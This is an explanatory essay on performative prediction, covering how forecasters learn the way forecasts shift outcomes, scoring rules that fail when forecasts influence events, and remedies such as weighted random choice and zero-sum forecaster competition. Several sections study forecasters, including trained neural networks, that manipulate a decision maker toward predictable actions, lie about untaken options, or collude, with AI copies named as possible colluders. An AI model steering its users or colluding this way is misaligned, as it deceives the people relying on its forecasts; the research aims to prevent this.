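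Let b* be the value the fit would approach if the forecaster repeated the same experiment indefinitely. The misspecification error is the largest difference, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk calculated from b*. It is zero if the family contains the true map. The statistical error is the largest difference between the risk calculated from b* and the risk calculated from the fitted b.

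The factor of two arises because the fitted map can be wrong about both the chosen model and the best one. For any model, the risk estimated from the map is off by at most the sum of the two errors. The map can therefore underestimate the chosen model's risk by up to that sum and overestimate the best model's risk by up to the same amount. Since the chosen model's estimated risk was no higher than the best model's, its true risk is higher by at most twice the sum.

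More data reduce only the statistical error. For the families in the paper, this error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Lin and Zrnic compare this with a search method that assumes no family of maps and has a guaranteed error proportional to n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters in the model. With five parameters, halving the guaranteed error takes 64 times as much data. If the family is wrong, the search method will do better with enough data, but a forecaster may never collect that much.

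### When the response levels off

Suppose attendance at the night market varies with a standard deviation of 2. If the true map is a straight line, the estimated fixed point would typically be within about 1.2 of the true one after 25 nights at each of the two announcements, and within about 0.6 after 100 nights at each.

Now suppose the response levels off at 14, because everyone who might come is already there. The newspaper gets the same results at 0 and 10 as before, so it fits the same line and announces 16.7. Only 14 people come, so the forecast is 2.7 too high. Thousands more nights at 0 and 10 wouldn't help, because the line already passes through the correct average at both. Retraining would have found the right answer in this case, because after announcing 0 and 10, the newspaper would have announced 14, and 14 people would have come.

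| Announcement | Fitted line | True attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 14 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 16.7 | 16.7 | 14 |

Assuming the wrong family doesn't always do so much harm. In an example from Lin and Zrnic, the forecaster announces a number θ from 0 to 1 as the chance that a coin lands heads, and the true chance is a curve, 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². The forecaster fits a straight line, 0.5 + bθ. If μ and η are both 0.1, the fit approaches b = 0.175, and the forecaster announces 0.635, very close to the best announcement, 0.634.

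The coin forecaster tried announcements across the whole range, and the fitted line was a good approximation near the announcement it chose. The newspaper tested 0 and 10 and relied on the line at 16.7, where it had no data. Lin and Zrnic ask for the trial models to be well spread out, which would have protected the newspaper if the spread had included some higher announcements.

The newspaper can also treat 16.7 as another trial. Once it sees an attendance of 14, the best line through all three results is about 10.4 + 0.25a, with a fixed point at 13.9. If it announced 13.9, attendance would be 14, so the forecast would be nearly right, although the line would still be wrong about attendance when the forecast is 0. Testing a fixed point this way takes only one announcement.

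The bound can be weak even when most people behave as the forecaster assumes. Suppose 95% of people follow the assumed rule and the other 5% do anything. If the loss never exceeds 1, Lin and Zrnic's result limits the extra loss from misspecification to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, which is a fifth of the scale. The actual extra loss may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

In their simulations, Lin and Zrnic varied how wrong the family was. In one, people could change their characteristics at a cost, and the method assumed that the cost rose with the square of the change. When that was true, the extra loss quickly approached zero. When the true cost rose with the power 2.5 or 3, the method still settled quickly, but on a model worse than the best one. A search that assumed no map improved slowly, and ordinary retraining stopped at a suboptimal model. They warn that their approach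 may be of little use to someone with almost no prior knowledge of how people react, and that a coarse model may represent some groups of people badly.

### A two-stage method for data that shift

Miller and colleagues had earlier analysed a case in which the family is particularly simple. In a *location family*, deploying θ adds a fixed multiple of θ to data that would otherwise have followed an unchanging distribution:

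z = z₀ + μθ.

The night market's straight line is an example in which μ is the slope, 0.4. In general, θ and z are lists of numbers, and μ is a matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each characteristic.

In the first stage, the forecaster deploys n random models, observes one record after each, and estimates μ by least squares. It then deploys the all-zero model n times, which gives n samples of z₀ with no shift. In the second stage, it adds the estimated shift to each of these samples to simulate the data that any θ would produce, and picks the θ with the lowest average loss.

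Because the method learns the shift directly, it needs far fewer samples than a search that only compares the losses of deployed models. When z and θ have about d entries each, the method needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ to get within Δ of the lowest possible risk, while the search needs about d²/Δ². With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, these expressions equal 1,000 and 1,000,000, though the actual numbers of samples also depend on constants omitted here.

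Both figures depend on the assumption that the performative risk is convex, so that it has a single valley and moving downhill leads to the best model. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex under a further condition on the map if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining. They also study *location-scale families*, where deploying a model can change the spread of the data as well as their average, and where the risk can be convex however strongly people react. The two-stage algorithm covers only location families.

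Stable and optimal forecasts can also differ because the forecast changes the spread of outcomes. Suppose that attendance at an event always averages 10, but announcing a forecast of θ gives it a standard deviation of θ/2. Announcing 10 matches the average and has an average squared error of 25. Announcing 8 misses the average by 2, but lowers the average squared error to 4 + 16 = 20.

Miller and colleagues tested the two-stage method in a simulator of credit applications, which Perdomo and colleagues had built from a real dataset. Applicants in the simulator adjust characteristics such as their number of credit lines to get a better score, without changing their true chance of default. When applicants reacted weakly, the two-stage method needed only a few thousand samples, while the search hadn't fully converged after a million. Both were more accurate than retraining. When applicants reacted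 a million times as strongly, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, and the search never produced useful results.

These differences are large, but the conditions favoured the method because the simulated applicants' characteristics shift in proportion to θ, as it assumes. The experiment therefore shows how quickly one can learn a location family, but not whether real borrowers form one.

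### Learning how many people take each action

Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, use the chain from forecast to reaction to outcome. They assume forecast-invariance, so the model affects the data only by changing which actions people take. If A is the action, the map splits into two parts:

D(θ) = (how many people take each action under θ) × (the data that follow each action).

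The method takes the right-hand part as known, or estimated from plentiful data, and learns the left-hand part. It assumes that there are only a few possible actions and that people choose the one whose benefit exceeds its cost by the most. The forecaster has to learn the distribution of these costs, which vary from person to person.

Their main example comes from a labour-market model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury. An employer hires everyone who scores above a threshold θ on an imperfect test. Before taking it, workers decide whether to pay for training. Training pays if its cost is below

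I(θ) = wage × (chance that a trained worker passes − chance that an untrained worker passes).

The share of workers who train is therefore the share whose costs are no higher than I(θ).

Suppose trained workers pass 80% of the time at one threshold and untrained workers 30%, so I is half the wage. If 40% of workers train, 40% must have costs of at most half the wage. At a much higher threshold, trained workers might pass 55% of the time and untrained workers 5%. I is again half the wage, so the employer can predict that 40% will train without trying this threshold. If a third threshold makes I equal to 60% of the wage and 55% of workers train, then between 40% and 55% of workers should train at any threshold where I is between 50% and 60% of the wage.

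The method uses a least-squares fit that requires the share who train never to fall as I rises. It doesn't assume a straight line or any other particular shape, so it could fit a response that levels off. Bracale and colleagues also show that a wrong benefit formula need not matter as long as the share taking each action rises consistently with the calculated advantage of that action, because the estimated costs then compensate for the error.

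They tested the estimates in simulations, including one with several actions, 500 deployed models and random errors in the observed shares. In the labour-market simulations, their method for choosing which thresholds to try approached the efficiency of the best possible design as the number of trials grew. But every cost and reaction came from a formula they had chosen. A real employer would also need to know that neither training costs nor the test scores of trained and untrained workers change with the threshold.

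### Why conditional forecasts make retraining stable

A forecaster can avoid learning how people choose their reactions by making a reaction-conditional forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that retraining then becomes much simpler. Let Fₜ be the current conditional forecast. If the forecaster refits it to plentiful data with a suitable measure of error, and the model is flexible enough to contain the truth, the next forecast is

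Fₜ₊₁(Y | A) = P(Y | A, do(Fₜ)).

With forecast-invariance, the right-hand side is P(Y | A), which doesn't depend on Fₜ. One round of retraining therefore produces the correct entry for every reaction that occurred, even if the previous forecast was badly wrong. Further rounds leave those entries unchanged.

At the bridge, a traffic service might begin by publishing a jam probability of 0.5 whether or not drivers divert. It would then record jams on 20% of the mornings when drivers divert and 80% of the other mornings. Its next report and every later one would give 0.2 and 0.8, whereas a single forecast for the same bridge never settles on one value.

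Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij show that these forecasts are also performatively optimal if the error measure counts only the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities. Ordinary squared error also includes the outcome's unpredictability, so a forecaster might reduce it by encouraging a reaction that makes the outcome more predictable.

Lending shows how easily the required invariance can fail. If high interest causes defaults, a lender can predict each applicant's chance of default separately for each interest rate. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest this in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, but note the harder problem that applicants may also change their finances to improve their scores, which breaks the relationship the model learned between those finances and default.

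Someone who wants the full outcome map still has to learn separately how likely each reaction is, perhaps with a method like the one from Bracale and colleagues.

### What exploration costs

A forecaster can find a stable model quickly if the map is smooth enough, but Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that finding an optimal one usually requires exploring the whole map, even when the map is very smooth. A forecaster who knows the map well enough to simulate it can do all the exploring on a computer. Otherwise, each trial requires using a model on real people.

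None of the experiments above estimated a map from real people's reactions to a deployed model. The credit simulator's applicants came from real records, but a formula determined how they responded. The experiments therefore give good evidence about how quickly each method learns a map of a given kind, but almost none about which kinds of map exist outside the simulator.

The first stage of Miller and colleagues' method would be hard to carry out at a real bank. It draws each trial model's parameters at random from a bell curve centred on zero, so a model is as likely to raise an applicant's score for missed payments as to lower it. The bank would lend to people who couldn't repay and turn away people who could. The bank would then have to collect the same number of additional records using a model that gave everyone the same score.

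A lender could try different models on different applicants at the same time, if one applicant's treatment doesn't affect another's behaviour. This isn't possible with a public traffic forecast, because every driver hears the same number. Lin and Zrnic note that real populations take time to respond. A lender that measured too early would record how people behaved under the previous model, and defaults may take years to appear.

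Bracale and colleagues count the losses from exploration in their analysis. They add up how much worse each deployed model is than the best one, and call the total *regret*. Exploring for longer gives a better map but means using more bad models. Their method works in episodes, each twice as long as the last. Each episode starts with trials, then uses the best model found. With their basic estimation method and two possible actions, the best number of trials in an episode of M deployments is about M^(3/4), which is 8 of 16 deployments but only 1,000 of 10,000. Total regret also grows roughly as M^(3/4), so the average regret per deployment falls over time, though someone still bears the losses from the early trials.

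A cautious forecaster could limit its tests to small changes in the forecast. If the night market's newspaper compared announcements of 9 and 11 instead of 0 and 10, no forecast would be far from its usual one. But the effect on attendance would be a fifth as large, so measuring the slope as precisely would take 25 times as many nights.

Small trials can also miss the reaction that matters most. If a newspaper tested only announcements between 0.01 and 0.3 for the bank's probability of failure, it would find that depositors always stayed and the chance of failure remained 0.05. It would fit a flat line and correctly announce 0.05. But the same line would imply that announcing 0.9 was harmless, even though it would cause a run.

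## Paying a forecaster for honest conditional forecasts

The methods for learning a map assume the forecaster wants to get it right. Someone who buys forecasts, or trains an AI system to make them, also has to set rewards so that the forecaster earns the most by reporting truthfully.

For events that a forecast can't affect, there is a standard way to do this. The *Brier score*, which comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, pays the forecaster −(p − y)², where p is the announced probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (The score is never positive, so a human forecaster would also want a fixed fee.) If the true probability is t, then

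expected score = −(p − t)² − t(1 − t).

The first term is a penalty for error, which is zero when p = t. The second is a penalty for unpredictability, which peaks at 0.25 for an even chance and is zero when the outcome is certain. A weather forecaster can't change t, so she controls only the error. If she thinks the chance of rain is 0.7, she expects to earn −0.21 by announcing 0.7 and −0.25 by announcing 0.9.

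Like the counterfactual oracle's payment, this is a proper scoring rule, so no report earns more on average than an honest one. It is also *strictly proper*, because every other report earns less. The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. It pays the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and developers train large language models on a version of it.

When the forecast affects the outcome, t becomes f(p), and the forecaster influences both terms. It can then earn more by making the event easier to predict.

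### Why single forecasts drift from the truth

The biased coin in the last section showed this, since its best-scoring announcement wasn't its fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such cases are typical. For a smooth map and the Brier score, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the map at the announcement. The left side is the forecast's error. For the coin, the slope is 0.2 and the announcement is a third above one half, so the error is about 0.07. A best-scoring announcement strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be a fixed point only if the map is flat there or the announcement is exactly one half. The paper proves a general version of this, in which someone draws a smooth map at random from a broad class. For any smooth, strictly proper rule, the chance that the best-scoring report is also a fixed point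 (again leaving out certainties) is zero.

The incentive can be strong even when people react only moderately to the forecast. Suppose f(p) = 0.5 + 0.6(p − 0.5), which has its only fixed point at 0.5. Announcing 0.5 earns −0.25. Announcing 1 raises the true probability to 0.8 and earns −0.2, so the forecaster does better by claiming certainty than by announcing the fixed point.

Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the error. If the map's slope always stays between −L and L, the announcement p that maximizes the expected Brier score is off by at most L × |p − ½|, and so by at most L/2. If L is below 1, the announcement is also within L/(1 − L) × |p − ½| of the fixed point. For example, if L is 0.2, the error is at most 10 percentage points and the distance from the fixed point is at most 12.5. In simulations with straight-line maps, the worst cases reached these bounds for slopes up to 0.5.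 The largest error shrank with steeper lines because the outcome then follows the forecast more closely.

The researchers generated 1,000 random linear maps for forecasts over five possible outcomes and found the best-scoring report for 948 of them; the other 52 runs took too long. The average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.100, roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. These figures depend on how the researchers generated the maps, so they are evidence that sizeable errors are common in a toy setting, but not of how large the errors would be for a real bank or bridge.

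A different strictly proper rule can help with yes-or-no events. It replaces the factor (p − ½) with another function of p, and the rule can be chosen to make that function as small as one likes. But every rule that makes it very small also makes accuracy far more valuable at some probabilities than at others. In the paper's example, an expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 but only a few cents near 1/2. An AI system trained with such a rule might also predict badly where the reward for accuracy was small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every map with a given limit on its slope.

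In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already used a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits to find that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation. Chan also constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate forecasts, though Oesterheld and colleagues note that the analysis covers only particular forms of the map from forecast to outcome.

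Even a forecaster restricted to fixed points would prefer some of them to others. At the bank, announcing 0.05 earns −0.0475 and announcing 0.9 earns −0.09, so the newspaper prefers the calm outcome. But if a run raised the probability of failure to 0.99, announcing 0.99 would earn about −0.01, and the newspaper would earn the most by causing the run.

One way to remove this motive is to have the forecaster choose what to announce as if the announcement couldn't affect the outcome's probability. Retraining does this, because each new model is fitted to data that the previous one produced. In a prediction market with many small traders, no trader can gain much by moving the price, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point. These methods don't favour the more predictable fixed point, but they can't produce a correct forecast if the map has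 no fixed point.

### The lie that no outcome tests

Conditional forecasts avoid the nonexistence problem, but they give the forecaster a new way to cheat. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* adapts an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A decision maker must choose between two actions. Action 0 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 1 with probability 0.25, whatever the forecaster says. The decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast probability of success and pays the forecaster the Brier score for that action's forecast.

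| Forecast for action 0 | Forecast for action 1 | Action taken | Chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.25 (true) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 (false) | 0.25 (true) | 1 | 0.25 | −0.19 |

The lie about action 0 halves the decision maker's chance of success and raises the forecaster's pay. Because the decision maker never tries action 0, the report is correct about what she observes but wrong about what would have happened had she tried it.

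The logarithmic score has the same problem. With natural logarithms, honesty earns about −0.69 and the lie about −0.56. Both rules pay more for correct forecasts of predictable outcomes, and an action that nearly always fails is highly predictable. (At the bridge, the temptation happens to vanish, because 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from one half.)

*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, gives an example from intensive care. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring single forecast is exactly 70%, because it is as close as the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care. If the hospital instead asks for two conditional forecasts, the forecaster does best by truthfully reporting 90% without extra care and falsely reporting an even higher risk with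 it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecaster scores −0.09 instead of the −0.16 it would have scored by telling the truth.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Suppose a decision maker consults one forecaster and always takes the action whose forecast she likes best. Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule, meaning one that ignores which outcomes she prefers, can then make honesty optimal while strictly rewarding accuracy about the action she takes.

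Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij generalise another part of that work. If the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, even a rule that considers her preferences can't ensure that only honest forecasts for the other actions are optimal. Those forecasts can affect the forecaster's pay only by changing the decision maker's choice, so a false one that leaves her choice unchanged earns the same as the truth.

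They also prove a theorem about less predictable decision makers. It assumes that:

- the outcome of each action doesn't depend on the forecast, so forecast-invariance holds;
- the decision maker's choice either follows from the forecast with certainty or leaves every action some chance;
- she applies an ordinary scoring rule to the entry for the action she takes;
- under that rule, a somewhat wrong forecast of an easy outcome can earn more than a correct forecast of a hard one.

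Any such rule pays best for a false forecast under some way of choosing actions, and this time the falsehood concerns an action she actually takes. Suppose that she takes action 1 only if the forecast for action 0 is at most 0.4 and the forecast for action 1 is at least 0.4. The true probabilities are 0.5 for action 0 and 0.25 for action 1. If the forecaster reports them honestly, she takes action 0 and pays −0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.4 for both, she takes action 1 and pays −0.21.

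This is a strange way to decide. The theorem shows that an ordinary scoring rule gives no guarantee to someone who knows nothing about how the forecast will influence the choice, not that every decision maker is this easy to exploit. The remedies below require stronger assumptions about the decision maker, more data or more forecasters.

| Remedy | Does she take the best action? | Is honesty about the action taken the only best report? | Is honesty about untaken actions the only best report? |
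|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random and weight the scores | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a share of the benefit | Yes | No | No |
| Add a small accuracy payment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Estimate the avoidable error | Not necessarily | Yes | Only if every action has some chance |
| Make forecasters compete | Yes | Yes | Only for actions with some chance |

### Choosing at random

If the decision maker sometimes takes the action that looks worse, the forecaster may be penalized for lying about it, but this randomness alone isn't enough to make honesty the best strategy. Suppose she takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Under the ordinary Brier score, honesty then earns about −0.244, and reporting 0.2 for action 0 earns about −0.203. The lie still earns more because its penalty applies only 10% of the time.

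Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that she also divide each score by the probability with which she chose the action. If S(a) is the expected score for the entry about action a, and P(a) is the probability that she takes it, the forecaster expects

Σ P(a) × S(a)/P(a) = Σ S(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing them. Each entry counts equally, and the best report is honest about every action. In the example, the forecaster earns −0.25 − 0.19 = −0.44 by reporting honestly. With the lie, the forecaster earns −0.34 on action 0 instead of −0.25, for a total of −0.53.

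Of the five remedies, only this one makes a single forecaster report truthfully on every action when there is just one decision. But it requires the decision maker to sometimes take even a terrible action at random. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij find it unclear whether the decision maker can estimate those probabilities from data without a bias that would undermine the forecaster's incentive to be truthful.

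Making bad actions rarer makes the payments more volatile. If an action has a 1 in 100 chance of being taken, the weighting multiplies its score by 100, so an honest 50% forecast would cost the forecaster 25 instead of 0.25. If an action has no chance of being taken, the payments no longer guarantee honest forecasts.

### Paying a share of the benefit

The decision maker can instead tie the forecaster's pay to her success. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that a forecaster who receives a fixed share of her *utility*, a number for how much she values the result, will lead her to the best action. If the forecaster gets $100 for each success, it expects $50 when she takes action 0 and $25 when she takes action 1, so it wants her to take action 0, and an honest report leads her to do so.

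Any report that ranks action 0 first earns $50, including forecasts of 0.5 and 0.25, 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01. She makes the right choice but can't rely on either number. This matters if she also needs to know how likely the best action is to fail, for example to decide how much money to set aside.

The method also requires the decision maker to put a value on every result in advance, which is easy for a sales campaign and hard for a pandemic policy. Hudson also notes that the outcome may change what she values or her ability to report it. If the forecaster's pay depends on how satisfied the decision maker says she is, the forecaster could profit from an action that changes her standards.

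Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij show how to recover honesty about the chosen action. Measure her utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose she knows that any two actions differ in expected utility by more than some amount Δ. She can then pay the forecaster

utility + Δ × accuracy,

where accuracy is a strictly proper score that also runs from 0 to 1. Changing the action costs the forecaster more than Δ in utility, and better accuracy can never make up more than Δ. The forecaster therefore leads her to the best action and then reports its chances truthfully.

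In the example, the two actions differ by 0.25, so she could set Δ to 0.2 and measure accuracy as 1 − (p − y)². An honest forecaster then earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. A forecaster who reports 0.9 for action 0 earns about 0.62, and one who tells the earlier lie earns about 0.41. She still learns little about action 1, because the forecaster earns the same for any forecast below 0.5 for that action.

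It is difficult to know the gap before receiving the forecast. Suppose action 0 has a cost that she overlooked when she set Δ, so that the actions are actually worth 0.26 and 0.25. If the forecaster's pay reflects the cost, honesty earns 0.41 and the old lie earns 0.4125, so lying is again more profitable. The paper gives a risky operation and a bold marketing campaign as cases where a large gap is plausible. For close decisions, where people most need a forecast, Δ must be tiny, and so must the reward for accuracy.

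### Paying only for the avoidable error

The Brier score goes wrong because its second term penalizes unpredictability. If the decision maker could penalize the forecaster only by (p − t)², a correct forecast of a hard outcome would be penalized no more than a correct forecast of an easy one. Statisticians call (p − t)² the *divergence* between the forecast and the truth.

She doesn't know t, but Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij show that she can estimate the divergence without bias if she observes at least two outcomes of the same action. Suppose she observes n outcomes, of which a share r are successes. Her estimate is

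(p − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second part corrects for the chance variation in r. Take two outcomes of action 0, which succeeds half the time, and a forecast of 0.2:

| Result | Probability | Estimated divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No successes | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| One success | 0.5 | −0.16 |
| Two successes | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The average is 0.09, which equals (0.2 − 0.5)². For an honest forecast of 0.5, the average is zero. Any single estimate can be far off, or even negative, but the incentive depends only on the average, so two outcomes are enough, although a forecaster who dislikes risk would prefer more.

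Under this rule, a forecaster neither gains nor loses by steering the decision maker towards a predictable action. Suppose he reports 0.2 for action 0 and 0.25 for action 1, and only the forecast for action 1 is correct. If these reports lead her to take action 1, he expects a charge of zero, as an honest forecaster would. The method therefore secures honesty about the action she takes but doesn't guarantee that she takes the right one. If every action has some chance of being taken and she observes enough outcomes of each, the forecaster can avoid a charge only by being honest about all of them. This works even if she doesn't know the chances.

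The same method works for single forecasts, because it requires only that a correct forecast exist. The newspaper would then earn the same for every fixed point, so it would have no financial reason to prefer either a bank run or calm, and the selection problem would remain.

The main drawback is that the method needs repeated outcomes, which must be independent and follow the same forecast under the same conditions. A hospital that treats many similar patients can meet this requirement if one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's. A newspaper can't observe the same bank failing or surviving twice after one announcement. Two bridges on the same rainy morning wouldn't give two independent outcomes, because the rain affects both.

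### Making forecasters compete

Hudson removes the reward for predictability by using two or more forecasters. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so their rewards always add up to zero. With two forecasters scoring S₁ and S₂, the first receives S₁ − S₂ and the second receives S₂ − S₁. If both forecasts are right, an outcome that is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so the difference stays at zero.

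The decision maker also needs a suitable way of combining their reports. In the main version, she considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. In the running example, suppose both forecasters know the true probabilities, 0.5 and 0.25:

- If both are honest, she takes action 0 and each expects zero.
- If one reports 0.2 for action 0, the other's 0.5 still leads her to take it. The liar scores −0.34 against −0.25 and so expects −0.09.
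- If both report 0.2 for action 0, she takes action 1 and each expects zero. But either could switch to the truth, have her take action 0, and expect 0.09 at the other's expense.
- If one reports 0.9 for action 1, she takes it, and the exaggeration costs that forecaster about 0.42.

The main theorem applies to two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. An *equilibrium* is a set of reports in which no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities, and all the forecasters report honestly about that action. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, and concludes that honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

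The guarantee for untaken actions is weaker. Both forecasters could report 0.1 for action 1 and lose nothing. A large enough lie is risky, because a rival may be able to get the action taken and expose it. Suppose action 1 succeeds with probability 0.4 and one forecaster reports 0.25. The rival can report slightly more than 0.5 for action 1, so that the decision maker takes it. The rival is then wrong by about 0.1 and the liar by 0.15, so the rival profits. Under the Brier score, this rules out reports below 0.3 in this case. But if action 1 succeeds with probability 0.25, as in the original example, even a report of zero is safe, because exposing it would require an equally large error. The logarithmic score would rule that report out, because it gives an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens.

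The decision maker could get strict honesty about everything by taking an action on which the forecasters disagree whenever there is one. Any lie that a rival doesn't share might then be tested. But forecasters who make small errors will disagree about almost everything, so her choice would have little to do with what she wants. More practically, she could randomise among the actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth. Forecasters must then be honest about all of those actions, and she never has to risk a catastrophic one. This is an advantage over the method of Chen and colleagues, which requires every action to have some chance of being chosen.

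Competition also makes detailed conditions manageable. If the actions are described too vaguely, a forecaster can still influence how someone carries them out. In Hudson's example, a diner uses conditional forecasts to choose a restaurant, and a forecaster can then nudge the diner towards a particular dish. Listing every dish at every restaurant would prevent this, but the list would be long. The diner can instead ask how one half of the list compares with the other, then split the chosen half again until one option is left. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons.

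The assumption that all the forecasters know the truth is strong. If their errors are small, the choice should still be nearly optimal. But if the forecasters disagree widely, a rule that uses the most favourable forecast for each action will tend to pick the action that someone has overestimated most.

### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision maker with randomly generated preferences was more likely to take actions whose forecast outcomes she preferred. Hudson deliberately set up the training so that the forecasting model could gain by influencing the decision maker's choice.

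Without any remedy, the model became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, because it steered her towards predictable ones. Its average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point her utility stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and her utility reached a higher level.

In one version of the experiment, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The two always scored the same, so the model gained nothing by changing the decision maker's choice, but a more accurate forecast would still put it ahead. In the other version, the model made two forecasts that competed with each other. They differed slightly because different parts of the network were switched off at random.

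A second experiment started from a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different forecasts removed this behaviour faster and more fully than retraining the model without the incentive. Competition against an identical copy did about as well as that retraining. Hudson speculates that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains when the decision maker takes the disputed action.

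These results support the theory in a setting built to match it. The competitors were versions of one network, so the experiments don't show what separate forecasters with different information would do, or whether they would cooperate against the decision maker.

### If the forecasters collude

Two colluding forecasters would defeat the scheme. Their payments always add up to zero, or to a constant if the decision maker also pays them fixed fees, so lying neither raises nor lowers their combined earnings. If both report 0.2 for action 0, the decision maker takes action 1 and halves her chance of success, while each forecaster expects a payment of zero. Her records show that the forecasters agreed with each other and were right about the action she took.

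The danger comes from outside interests. Suppose a supplier profits from action 1. Even a single forecaster working for the supplier could bring it about by reporting 0.51, but would lose about 0.07 in expected score against an honest rival. If she pays $1,000 per point, that loss is about $70, which the supplier may be happy to cover. With both forecasters on its side, the supplier would have no loss to cover.

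The pair still have to trust each other, since either could gain 0.09 by breaking the agreement and telling the truth about action 0. A side payment made only if both lied could remove that temptation. Two copies of the same AI system might not need an agreement if each could predict that the other would lie.

With an honest third forecaster, the two liars again lose by lying. If they report 0.2 for action 0 and the third reports 0.5, the decision maker takes action 0. The third then expects 0.09, and each liar expects −0.045. The 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that forecasters who change their reports together can also help the decision maker. When she averages the forecasts instead of using the most favourable ones, one honest forecaster among many may be unable to change her choice, but all the others acting together can correct a lie that would have misled her, and profit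 from it. This protection fails if the group includes every forecaster, because such a group has nothing to gain by correcting the lie.

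## How central banks build forecasts for alternative interest-rate paths

A central bank that forecasts inflation also controls one of the main influences on it. When the bank raises its policy rate, the short-term interest rate that it sets, borrowing becomes more expensive, people spend less, and inflation usually falls over the next year or two. As Goodhart (2009) points out in *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption*, the bank therefore can't forecast inflation without assuming something about its own future decisions. The sequence of future policy rates that it assumes is called the *rate path*. An inflation forecast is then one entry in a conditional forecast, with the rate path as its condition.

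Suppose the policy rate is 4% today, financial markets expect 3.5% in a year's time, and the bank's own committee expects to set 3%. The bank has three usual choices:

- a *constant path*, which keeps the rate at 4%;
- a *market path*, which falls to 3.5%, as implied by the current prices of longer-term loans and bonds;
- its *own path*, which falls to 3%.

Most central banks began with constant paths. Goodhart describes a shift to market paths when many banks were planning to raise rates gradually in 2004–06, which made a constant path hard to defend. New Zealand had already adopted its own path, and Norway and Sweden followed. Galí (2010), in *Are Central Banks' Projections Meaningful?*, lists Australia and Switzerland among the banks that used constant paths at about that time, and the European Central Bank, Japan and the Bank of England among those that used market paths. (The next section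 covers current practice.)

A central bank's forecast is its best guess about what will happen only if it is based on the interest-rate path the bank expects to set. A bank may forecast 3% inflation if interest rates stay constant, but expect 2% because it intends to raise them. The 3% forecast shows why the rise is needed.

### Why the rates alone don't settle the forecast

It might seem that the forecaster could put any rate path into an economic model and read off the resulting inflation. But inflation today also depends on the inflation people expect, since firms that expect higher costs raise their prices early. Suppose that

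this year's inflation = 0.5 + 0.75 × the inflation people expect next year,

and that the bank publishes a path holding its rate at 3% for two years. If people think the bank would abandon the path and raise rates as soon as inflation picked up, they might expect 2% next year. Inflation this year is then 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0%. If they think the bank would stay at 3% whatever happened, they might expect 4%, and inflation this year is 3.5%.

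The published rates are the same in both cases. In the first, people believe the bank would abandon its path if inflation rose, and this belief keeps inflation down, so the bank never has to abandon it. Its record of rates therefore doesn't show what it would have done.

The two beliefs also imply different *real interest rates*, meaning the rate after subtracting expected inflation. With the rate at 3%, the real rate is 1% if people expect 2% inflation and −1% if they expect 4%. Cheaper borrowing would encourage spending and probably widen the gap further, though this simple formula doesn't include that effect.

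Another form of the selection problem arises in the models that central banks use, even though the forecast is conditional on the interest-rate path. *Constant Interest Rate Projections without the Curse of Indeterminacy* (Galí, 2008) shows that if a forecaster fixes the rate path in a standard small model and specifies nothing else about policy, infinitely many inflation forecasts fit that path. In each of them, people's expectations are consistent with what follows.

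To get a single forecast, the modeller adds a *policy rule*, a formula for how the bank sets its rate in response to the economy. With the numbers from Galí's 2010 paper, the whole model has three lines:

output gap = output gap expected next quarter − (policy rate − inflation expected next quarter)

inflation = 0.99 × inflation expected next quarter + 0.1 × output gap + cost shock

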